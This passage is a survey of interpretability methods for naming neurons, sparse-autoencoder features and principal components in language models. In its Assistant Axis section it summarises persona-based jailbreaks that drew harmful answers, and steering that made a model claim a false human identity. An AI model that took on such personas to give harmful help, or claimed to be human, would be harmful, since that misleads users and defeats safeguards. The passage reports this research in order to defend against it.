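Bolukbasi and colleagues don't claim that every direction in BERT is meaningless outside one collection. They distinguish three cases:

- **Local concept:** similar sentences form a cluster, but no direction leads to more of them.
- **Dataset-level concept:** the concept becomes more common along a direction, but only within the region that one collection fills.
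- **Global concept:** the concept becomes more common along the same direction throughout the space.

To look for global concepts, they sorted each collection by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups and counted how often a token such as "quick" occurred in each. A neuron-token pair passed if the count rose or fell steadily through all five groups. Five random counts would pass 1.7 percent of the time, because 2 of their 120 possible orderings are steady. For 915 fairly common tokens, between 22.7 and 29.6 percent of the pairs passed in any one collection, and 1.9 percent passed in all four.

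Some neurons do keep part of their meaning across collections. The last figure is higher than the roughly 0.5 percent we would expect if results in the four collections were unrelated, which is the product of their pass rates. The 1.7 percent chance rate applies only to a single collection. The directions of change are stronger evidence. In about five out of six pairs that passed everywhere, the token's frequency changed in the same direction in all four collections, whereas unrelated trends would agree only one time in eight.

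That meaning may be broad. The tokens that changed steadily along the most neurons included the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was", which could happen if neurons track tense, quoted speech or whether a sentence is a question. A researcher reading about songs and battles could easily overlook such generic situational factors.

Some kinds of neuron may have more stable meanings than others. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that raise the probability of one particular next token should behave consistently whatever the text is about. Its strongly activating prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied text collection. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation only in certain contexts.

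### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have repeated the whole BERT study on a current language model. The closest test may be the one De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran on Qwen3.6-27B in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. For each of 334 concepts, they used the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept as a direction, so they knew what each direction was supposed to mean. They then collected eight passages that matched the direction well and asked a language model to pick the concept from ten candidates.

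| Source of the eight passages | Concepts identified |
|---|---|
| Best matches in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% |
| Written by a model trained to activate the direction | 95.8% |
| New texts known to contain the concept | 99.4% |

The best matches from the web failed to identify more than a third of the concepts, although guessing would have been right 10 percent of the time. The test doesn't show whether those passages shared a misleading pattern or no pattern, and a larger collection might have done better. For sparse-autoencoder features, web passages led to better descriptions than specially written passages did. But the available examples for these features can also be incomplete. In *From Input to Output* (2026), one feature responded strongly to the programming keyword "endforeach", which its available examples didn't include.

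Changing the collection can also matter when researchers use labels to select neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers to predict from neuron activations whether a model's answer was wrong, using five language models and six subjects, including law, finance and science. On average, a classifier ranked a random wrong answer above a random correct one 78% of the time on the subject used for training and 56% of the time on other subjects. Guessing would give 50%. However, each classifier was trained on about 1,000 questions with at least 322,000 neurons to select from, so it may have learned patterns specific to the subject even if the model also had a general signal of error.

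*From Heads to Neurons* (2026) reports a more stable result in models that process both images and text. The researchers chose groups of neurons using one image collection, COCO, and then switched them off in four tests on three other datasets. In each test, switching off the most influential group shared between tasks reduced performance, by 5 to 37 percent. Neurons can therefore stay important when the data change, but this doesn't show that a name taken from their top examples would still fit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a name can also fit new texts even if the model doesn't use the direction it describes.

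## Naming features from the whole range of activations

The annotators in the BERT study looked for something ten sentences had in common, but nobody checked whether their descriptions predicted the neuron's response to other sentences. Automated naming, which Delisle and Tan used on GPT-2's features, adds that check by scoring each name on how well it predicts activations on other text.

### Turning a name into a prediction

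Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to name neurons in the MLPs of GPT-2. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts, with the activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give a language model only the description and have it predict the activation on each token of other texts.
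4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The correlation between real and predicted activations depends mostly on the strong activations. Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the activations predicted from the name are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the prediction misses one of the two tokens that activated the neuron.

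Even so, few neurons received good names. According to AI Singapore's 2024 reprint of OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about a third of one percent, had a description that scored at least 0.8. Most of those neurons were not very interesting. OpenAI also warns in its own summary that a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

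### Strong examples and random ones

Bills and colleagues also tried random texts, but GPT-4 wrote better descriptions from strongly activating ones, according to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Random texts also caused problems in scoring because most neurons are rarely active. If a neuron activates on one token in 1,000, ten random excerpts of 64 tokens have a 53 percent chance of containing no activation, which leaves nothing to correlate.

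Researchers therefore often score names on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, which inflates the scores of names written from top-activating examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores when it uses only random excerpts. The autoencoder features still score higher than the baselines, particularly in early layers, so their advantage doesn't come only from the choice of excerpts.

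*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests GPT-4's descriptions more strictly, treating each one as a claim that the neuron activates on all inputs that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates. Interventions on the neurons also gave little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their descriptions implied.

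### Sampling by activation level

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to the MLP of a one-layer transformer and studied 4,096 of its features. They wanted each description of when a feature activates to fit varied data, including texts written to test it, and to be consistent with the feature's effects on later layers. For automated naming, they drew examples from different levels of activation, not only the highest.

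Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adopted this kind of sampling in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and compared it with the alternatives on over 500 autoencoder features from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each and wrote a name.

They scored each name on 100 excerpts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 that did not. In the detection test, a language model used the name to decide which excerpts activated the feature. In the fuzzing test, it decided whether the tokens marked in an excerpt were the ones that activated the feature. For the third score, a small model rated how similar each excerpt was to the name, and the score measured how well these ratings separated the activating excerpts from the others. The table shows the median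 scores, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Examples used to write the name | Fuzzing | Detection | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating excerpts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Samples from every activation level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random name) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling from every level improved the first two scores by 4 and 2 points, a small gain compared with the differences between features. With names from top-activating examples, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores between 0.64 and 0.83. Showing the model 40 excerpts instead of 10 improved the same two scores by 3 points each. The similarity score, however, was higher for names written from top-activating examples.

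Names from top-activating examples were better at rejecting excerpts that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the excerpts that activated it weakly. The average does not show this trade-off, and a test that used only strong activations would not have revealed the misses. However, the actual test drew equally from every activation level, which suits names written from the same kind of sample.

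Two features show how either approach can fail. Llama used the strongest examples to name one feature after the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. The wider sample also contained "buff" and "Buffy", the title character of a television series, so the feature seems to respond to a string of letters at least as much as to a concept. The broader name raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

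For the other feature, the strongest examples led to a name about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89. The wider sample led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Including weaker examples apparently kept the model from finding a real pattern.

People did no better than Llama at the same task. Their names for 100 features scored almost the same as Llama's, at 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. The choice of examples is therefore a problem for people reading chess boards as well as for automated pipelines.

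In the invented chess dataset where a component tracked only forced king moves, for example, the highest-scoring tenth contains 1,000 positions. The king must move in 500 of them and is in danger in 550. In each of the other tenths, the king is in danger in about 100 positions and never has to move. A sample of ten positions from each tenth would therefore include about nine with ordinary scores where the king is in danger, enough to cast doubt on the name "king in danger".

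### Near misses

Wide sampling doesn't help choose between two candidate names if they differ only on inputs that the sample rarely contains. EleutherAI, a research organisation, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The name "the word 'stop'" is too broad, so it has low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, so it has low recall.

A test with random inactive excerpts could easily miss the fault in the broad name. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, a hundred excerpts of 32 tokens (3,200 tokens in total) will contain it 0.32 times on average, so the test will usually find no errors in the broad name. Random chess positions could miss a similar fault, because few of them contain a check that the player can answer without moving the king.

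Paulo and colleagues suggest taking the inactive examples from inputs that activate features with similar directions, because these inputs are more likely to be near misses. They cite work that found many existing names could not distinguish a feature from its closest neighbours. A researcher who already has a rival name can do better by collecting inputs that fit only one of the two names.

### Top examples in 2026

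Automated naming is still often based on top-activating examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), each name comes from a feature's ten highest-activating sentences. The paper's main argument is that choices in the naming pipeline cause most of the variation in scores, which is a reason not to compare scores from different pipelines.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) also uses top-activating examples to name neurons, in a transformer that allows only a few neurons to be active at once. GPT-4o-mini then classified ten active and ten inactive examples it had not seen before. Over 100 neurons, its accuracy was 87 percent for the sparse model and 67 percent for an ordinary model of the same width.

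The active test examples came from the whole range, but each example's chance of being selected was proportional to its activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 9 on a tenth of its active examples and 1 on the rest. Half the active test examples will come from the strongest tenth. A name that fits only that tenth could still be right on 15 of the 20 test examples, or 75 percent, provided it excludes the inactive ones.

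### Good scores from random networks

A good score shows that a name predicts activations, but not that the network learned anything by training. Heap and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of the same models:

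- **Randomised:** every weight matrix contained random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. One variant kept the trained token vectors.
- **Untrained:** the weights were those the model had before training.
- **Control:** the weights were the trained ones, but each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

For each autoencoder, they named 100 random features and scored the names by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomised versions scored worse in the smallest models.

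Features from the random networks often responded to a single token. In a fully randomised network, the top examples for one feature contained "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described them as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another feature, from a network that kept the trained token vectors, responded to "small", and its name mentioned adjectives of size. That name sounds like a concept, but the network could produce the feature just by carrying the word's identity forward.

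Random weights can do this because they always map the same vector to the same output. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few features are still active, so an autoencoder can find them. The control removes this regularity by giving a word a different vector each time it occurs.

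Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks make the features sparser than they were in the input. Their small simulations give some support to both explanations but don't establish which matters more in language models.

To distinguish simple features from more abstract ones, they used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the activation on token i. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Only the trained model had features that combined high entropy with good naming scores.

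A high average naming score is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned abstract features. This doesn't show that the features of trained networks are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion. Naming scores did distinguish the trained version of Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer from a random one, and autoencoders recovered far more of the board from ChessGPT when its weights were trained than when they were random.

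Paulo and colleagues ran a different control, using a trained language model with a random autoencoder. Names for the autoencoder's features scored only 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection. Together, the two results suggest that naming scores measure how well a set of directions fits the regularities in the activations, whether those come from training or from the text. In BERT, the top ten sentences for random directions had shown patterns as often as those for neurons, so scoring a name on further examples can expose a weakness that reading only the top examples does not.

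### Naming a feature after its effect on the output

Some features are easier to describe by what they do to the output. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and a reader cannot tell which from examples of full stops.

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that made the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activated it had no simple pattern, and its name scored only 0.6 on detection. To name features by their effects, they strengthened each feature while the model processed ten prompts, then showed Llama 3.1 8B the tokens whose probability rose most.

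They tested these names on text that Gemma wrote with and without the intervention. A second language model estimated how probable the name was as a description of each text:

intervention score = average log p(name | altered text) − average log p(name | normal text)

If the altered text makes the name ten times as probable, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat a few words, which are easy to name. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared interventions that changed the model's predictions by equal amounts.

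In a late layer, features with poor fuzzing scores tended to have slightly better intervention scores, so a feature that is hard to name from its inputs may still have a clear function. Features of the random autoencoder had no describable effect on the output, even in late layers. But intervention scores were low for all features in early layers, where many steps of computation remain before the output.

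In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) try to name features without collecting text or having a language model write the names. Their WeightLens method uses a transcoder, a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. They compare each transcoder feature's weights with the model's token vectors to find tokens that should activate the feature or that the feature should make more likely. They also take candidate tokens from strongly connected features in earlier layers.

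They then run the model and keep only the input tokens that activate the feature. They report that this method matches or outperforms existing ones on features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. The method cannot name features that depend on context, and they have no equivalent check for output tokens.

### Giving a feature several meanings

A feature may also need more than one name. For such cases, Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed CircuitLens, which groups examples by how the network produced the activation. They divide a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and sample 100 examples, weighting each example by 1/*n*^0.9, where *n* is the number of examples in its bin. A bin with 10,000 examples has only about twice the total weight of one with ten, so rare strong activations remain well represented.

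For each example, they identify the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to the activation. The similarity of two examples is the number of contributors they share, divided by the number that appear in either. If A, B and C contributed to one activation and B, C and D to another, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. A clustering algorithm groups similar examples, and a language model names each group, then combines the names into one description.

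This could help where examples look alike but activate a feature for different reasons, or look different but activate it for the same reason. In principle, it could separate positions where the king is in check from those where it has to move but is not in check, if the network detected the two in different ways. If both activated the feature through the same earlier component, the method would group them together, and the researcher would again need examples chosen to tell them apart.

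### Features named for a name's role

Even an accurate name may describe only a small part of an activation vector. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Tom and Mary went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the model should predict "Mary". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the last token's activations in layer 9.

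For each of 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when the name was the right answer and nearly inactive when it belonged to the giver. Such a feature for Mary could naturally be named "Mary is the recipient". But the 15 most selective features together explained only 30.7 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7 percent for the whole autoencoder. The remaining variance may reflect the place, the object or the structure of the sentence.

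Variance can be a poor guide to importance, so the 31 percent figure doesn't show how much the 15 features contribute to the model's answers. Munigety therefore also removed features and measured the change in the logit gap between the right name and the wrong one. Removing a single feature lowered this gap by an average of 0.67, from about 3.8, on sentences where the feature's preferred name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other sentences. With all 15 removed, the model still answered correctly 98 percent of the time, so it must have other ways to find the recipient.

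The most selective features didn't have the largest effects. Munigety measured selectivity by dividing a feature's average activation when its name was the answer by its average activation when that name belonged to the giver.

| Feature | Selectivity ratio | Drop in logit gap when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

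Across ten features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56. With so few features, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time, and Dan's feature had a small effect despite having the lowest selectivity. Selectivity is a ratio, so it also becomes very large when the activation in the giver's role is close to zero, whatever the feature does in the recipient's role. The result is a good reason not to substitute selectivity for an intervention, but it is weak evidence that highly selective features have smaller effects.

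When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features still activated at almost their usual strength, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 in that comparison. For eight names absent from the autoencoder's training data, different features dominated. One of them responded most strongly to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, so it may represent something broader than a single name. These results come from one small model and one task, and the autoencoder was trained only on sentences built from the same template.

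### The case for the strongest examples

Naming a feature from its strongest examples can be reasonable when the feature is rarely active. A feature contributes ten times as much to a sparse autoencoder's sum at an activation of 10 as at an activation of 1. If a feature's weak activations are mostly noise, a name that ignores them may be clearer and more useful, as with the food feature.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens, 1 on another 900, and 0 everywhere else. The 100 strongest tokens account for 53 percent of its total activation and 92 percent of its total squared activation, which determines most of its variance. A name that fits only those 100 tokens would miss 90 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active but describe most of what the feature contributes.

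Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, argue that because features are so rarely active, predicting only whether a feature is on or off could capture most of its variance. A good name should therefore identify weak activations as well as strong ones. In the example above, however, an on-or-off prediction would explain only about a third of the variance. It would explain about 96 percent if the feature instead had an activation of 6 on half of its active tokens and 4 on the other half. The better approach therefore depends partly on how much a feature's activations vary across its active tokens, which researchers can check before choosing examples.

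The size of a feature's contribution is an imperfect proxy for its effect on the output, because later layers can amplify small contributions or respond little to large ones. Researchers could measure the effect directly by removing a feature only where it is weak, then only where it is strong, and comparing how much the model's predictions change.

The argument for using strong examples is weaker for principal components, because nearly every input has a nonzero score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the most extreme 1 percent of inputs account for only about 8 percent of the component's variance. An exception is a component dominated by a few huge activations, such as the first component in GPT-2's middle layers. The extreme tokens there account for most of the variance, but their common property is their position in the text.

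## Where principal components were named with more success

A chat model usually answers as a helpful AI assistant, but a user can ask it to write as another character, such as a pirate, a therapist or a ghost. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used principal component analysis to find the main ways such characters differ in models' activations. They took the first component to represent closeness to the default assistant, then tested whether this interpretation predicted the models' behaviour.

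### Averaging activations over 275 roles

The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, they followed the same steps:

1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as engineer, oracle and hive, and wrote five instructions for each.
2. The model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI) or not at all. The researchers treated full and partial role-play as separate sets and kept every set with at least ten responses.
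4. They averaged the activation vectors of all response tokens in a set, usually at the middle layer, to get one role vector.
5. They subtracted the mean of the role vectors and computed the principal components.

The last two columns of the table list some of the roles that best matched each end of the first component.

| Model | Role vectors | Components needed for 70% of variance | One end | Other end |
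|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | Bohemian, trickster, bard | Engineer, analyst, researcher |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | Ghost, hermit, wraith | Interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

The first component explains at least as much variance as any later one, so it explains at least 17.5 percent in Gemma, 8.8 percent in Qwen and 3.7 percent in Llama.

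The roles had similar positions along the first component in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between every pair of models. Agreement was weaker for later components. On the second, Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but both were below 0.61 with Gemma. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was only 0.56, and both were almost unrelated to Gemma. Lu and colleagues put question marks after their names for the third components, such as "empathetic to blunt" in Qwen.

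They also had each model answer the 240 questions as itself and measured where the average of those responses fell on each component. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was within 0.03 of one end of the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the other nine leading components. They had not used the default responses to compute the components, so this was a real test of the name.

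A second analysis replaced the roles with 240 character traits. Its first component ran from traits like "calm" and "conscientious" to traits like "flippant" and "mercurial", again with good agreement between the models.

### Why role vectors are easier to name than raw activations

Every role answered the same questions, so differences between roles could not come from the subject matter of the questions. In ordinary text, subject matter would probably account for much more of the variance than the speaker's character.

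Averaging then removes most of the variation between individual tokens. Suppose the role contributes a variance of 1 to an activation and everything else about the token contributes 100. In the raw activations, the role accounts for about 1 percent of the variance. If the researchers average 1,000 independent tokens per role, the other variance falls to 100/1,000 = 0.1, and the role accounts for 91 percent. Tokens in the same response aren't independent, so a real average removes less, but each role can have up to 1,200 responses. The averages also leave out the first token of the text, which can dominate a principal component if included.

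Each role vector also came with a label, such as "bard", whereas a researcher who looks at the top twenty chess boards has to guess what they share. With only about 400 vectors, it is practical to look at the whole range. Lu and colleagues plotted every role along each component and listed the roles at both ends.

This design produces a narrower result. On 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the components of the role vectors explained 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance in the activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. The leading component also depends on which roles are in the list. If all 275 had been office jobs, the main difference between them might have been something like seniority or technical knowledge. Similarly, in the work on true and false statements, truth appeared along a leading component only after researchers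 had removed larger sources of variation.

### Testing the name by steering

For most of their interventions, Lu and colleagues used a direction they call the Assistant Axis. They computed it as the average vector of the default responses minus the average of the fully role-playing vectors. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models, so at least half of its squared length lay along that component. They also repeated their main tests with the first component.

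To test identity, the researchers told each model to act in one of 50 roles close to the assistant, such as debugger or lawyer, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen in the debugger role said it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. All three models took on new identities more often under steering, though Gemma tended to take on nonhuman ones. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

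Another test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get harmful answers by giving the model a new persona. They succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same kinds of questions without a jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant made harmful answers significantly less common. The steered models usually still responded, but redirected the user to something harmless.

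Constant steering changes every response, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried a method that acts only when the activation falls too low along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the activation vector, v is the axis and τ is the lowest value allowed for h · v. If v has length one, τ is 5 and h · v is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises h · v to 5. If h · v is 6, nothing changes. Applying this to several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent, with little effect on four tests of ability, including mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers chose the layers and τ by comparing many settings on these same measures, so the gains on new data may be somewhat smaller.

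Steering along the first component had similar effects on identity and jailbreaks, but the component was less effective than the Assistant Axis when the researchers used it to set a lower limit.

The component's name also did not fit Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B. In that model, the default assistant did not lie at either end of the first component, and the component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others. Lu and colleagues recommend computing the difference between the two averages in any new model, because the first component may not have the same meaning there.

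### Tone and style as a rival explanation

The roles at the two ends differ in writing style as well as in how closely they resemble an assistant. Bards and ghosts write poetically, while analysts and reviewers write plain, organised prose. The label "plain or theatrical style" would fit the lists about as well as "close to or far from the assistant", and would also explain why strong steering produces mystical language.

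Two other results fit the stylistic name. In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues used the text of each user message to predict where the model's next response would lie on the Assistant Axis. The predictions explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last response. Requests for checklists and technical explanations led to positions near the assistant, while requests for a particular literary voice led away from it. One would expect this if the axis tracked the kind of text the user had just asked for.

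The other result comes from the base version of Gemma, which had no training as an assistant. The researchers fed it the trained version's responses and repeated the analysis. The first components of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.93. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned this distinction from its original training text. But the base model was only reading the responses, so a model doesn't have to be playing the assistant for the component to appear. Differences in the text, including its style, could be enough to produce it.

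Some of the steering results are hard to explain by style alone. Alex Carter's introduction is ordinary professional prose, yet it gives a false human identity. If steering towards the assistant only made the writing plainer, a jailbroken model should still give harmful instructions in plain language, but the steering made such answers less common. The axis therefore seems to affect identity and willingness to help with harmful requests as well as tone.

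In Qwen, the researchers assigned a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first response was from the assistant end of the component, the more often the second response was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the component doesn't simply measure harmfulness, since "demon" led to more harmful answers than "angel" even though both were about equally far from the assistant end. Professional roles like engineer lie near the assistant end, so a score near that end doesn't show that the model is answering as itself.

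Lu and colleagues' main experiments change the persona without holding style constant. A suitable test would have the default assistant write poems while identifying as an AI, and have a ghost persona write checklists. The poems should score higher if the component tracks closeness to the assistant, and the checklists should score higher if it tracks style. As a control, the researchers could also steer with the difference in activations between plain and poetic responses written by the assistant under its usual identity.

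### AxBench

The Assistant Axis is only one favourable case, and a benchmark that applies the same procedure to many concepts gives a better idea of how often a leading component is useful. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for finding a concept's direction on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, the methods could learn from 144 short texts, half of which contained it.

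In the detection task, a method scored new texts by how strongly the concept was present. The measure is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some of the texts without the concept were near misses that used a related word in a different sense.

In the steering task, the researchers added a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it followed an unrelated instruction. A language model then gave the response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of these, so it is low if any rating is low. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and ratings of 0, 2 and 2 give 0.

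| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two group averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

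Principal component analysis did worse than most of the other methods at both detection and steering, though Wu and colleagues call its detection score impressive for a method that doesn't learn from labels. In steering, it did about as well as linear probes, which were almost perfect at detection. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be poor at producing it.

The setup was difficult for principal component analysis because Wu and colleagues computed the component only from texts that contained the concept. Centring removes whatever all the tokens in those texts share, which may include much of the concept, and the first component then captures whatever varies most among the tokens. They found no significant difference when they also included texts without the concept, which suggests that other properties of the text usually varied more than the concept did.

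A few extreme tokens may have contributed, since Delisle and Tan found that first and special tokens can dominate the first component in Gemma-2-2B. Linear artificial tomography did slightly better in AxBench, at 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering. It takes the differences between random pairs of activation vectors, rescales them to the same length so that a few very long ones don't dominate the result, and finds their first principal component.

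The low ranking of sparse autoencoders may also be due as much to how researchers choose and label features as to the features themselves. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and label features, and they report steering performance close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615. Researchers could likewise use labelled data to choose among later principal components, but AxBench tested only the first.

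### What the difference between two averages adds

The best method for detecting concepts in AxBench is also the simplest. It takes the model's average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. The Assistant Axis uses the same method.

An invented example shows why subtracting averages often works better than taking the first principal component. Suppose a concept moves activations by a distance of 1, and a generic factor, such as text length, moves them by 3 at right angles to it. Each is present in half of the texts, independently of the other. By the formula *q*(1 − *q*)*a*², the concept has a variance of 0.25 and the generic factor 2.25, so the first component points along the generic factor. But the factor is equally common in texts with and without the concept, so subtracting one average from the other cancels it and leaves the concept's direction.

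The cancellation fails when the generic factor is more common in one group. In the invented chess dataset from the study of the king token, the king had to move in 34 percent of the positions where it was in danger and in none of the safe ones. Suppose danger shifts the activations by 1 and a forced king move shifts them by 3. The difference between the group averages is then 1 along the danger direction and 0.34 × 3, or about 1, along the forced-move direction. Even if every position is labeled correctly, the resulting direction reflects forced moves about as much as danger.

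AxBench may have a similar problem. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts that contained the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote those that did not. The first group came from the genre that suited the concept, such as code or mathematics, while the second was a mixture of genres. A difference between the averages could therefore partly reflect the texts' author or genre. The near misses in the evaluation help to check this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. But word counts alone scored 0.914, so much of the detection task was possible without the model's activations.

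The larger limitation is that researchers must first know which concept to label. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis only after the first component had suggested that closeness to the assistant was a major difference between roles. A leading component may be most useful for suggesting a concept, for which researchers can then collect labelled examples to find a better direction and test the name.

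### A benchmark for locating what a model uses

Principal components did better in a benchmark that let researchers choose among all of them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different methods could locate a specific quantity that a language model uses to reach its answer.

One of their quantities is the carried digit in addition. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, while adding 30 and 47 requires no carrying. The researchers run the model on "17 + 25", but replace the features that supposedly represent the carried digit with their values from "30 + 47". If the model relies on those features in the expected way, its answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such replacements that produce the predicted answer.

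They also used easy science questions with four possible answers. Here the quantities were the position of the correct answer in the list and the letter next to it. Some replacement questions had the letters in random order, so that a change in position and a change in letter predicted different outputs.

For each method, the researchers used training examples with known predicted answers to select the features to replace. The table shows scores averaged over layers. The researchers trained the "learned directions" specifically for the quantity, using distributed alignment search.

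| Quantity and model | Learned directions | Single activations | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 2B | 88 | 82 | 78 | 70 |
| Answer position, Gemma-2 2B | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 8B | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 |
| Carried digit, Gemma-2 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 |
| Carried digit, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 |

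Principal components beat sparse-autoencoder features by 8 to 17 points on the science questions and roughly tied with them on addition. But they were no better overall than single entries of the activation vector, and 10 points worse for the carried digit in Llama. A full set of principal components contains the same information as the original entries, along rotated axes. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to think that the model computes along the axes of greatest variance.

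The result also provides little evidence about naming, because nobody had to guess a component's meaning from its top-activating examples. The researchers started with a quantity and used examples of it to select a set of components, some of which could have very little variance.

Later work suggests that relying on linear directions is a limitation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers new entries to the benchmark, reports that methods using nonlinear functions during training were substantially better at locating such quantities. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that models local regions of activation space. On a simpler multiple-choice task from the same benchmark, it beat sparse autoencoders by up to 15 points, and in Gemma it also beat principal components.
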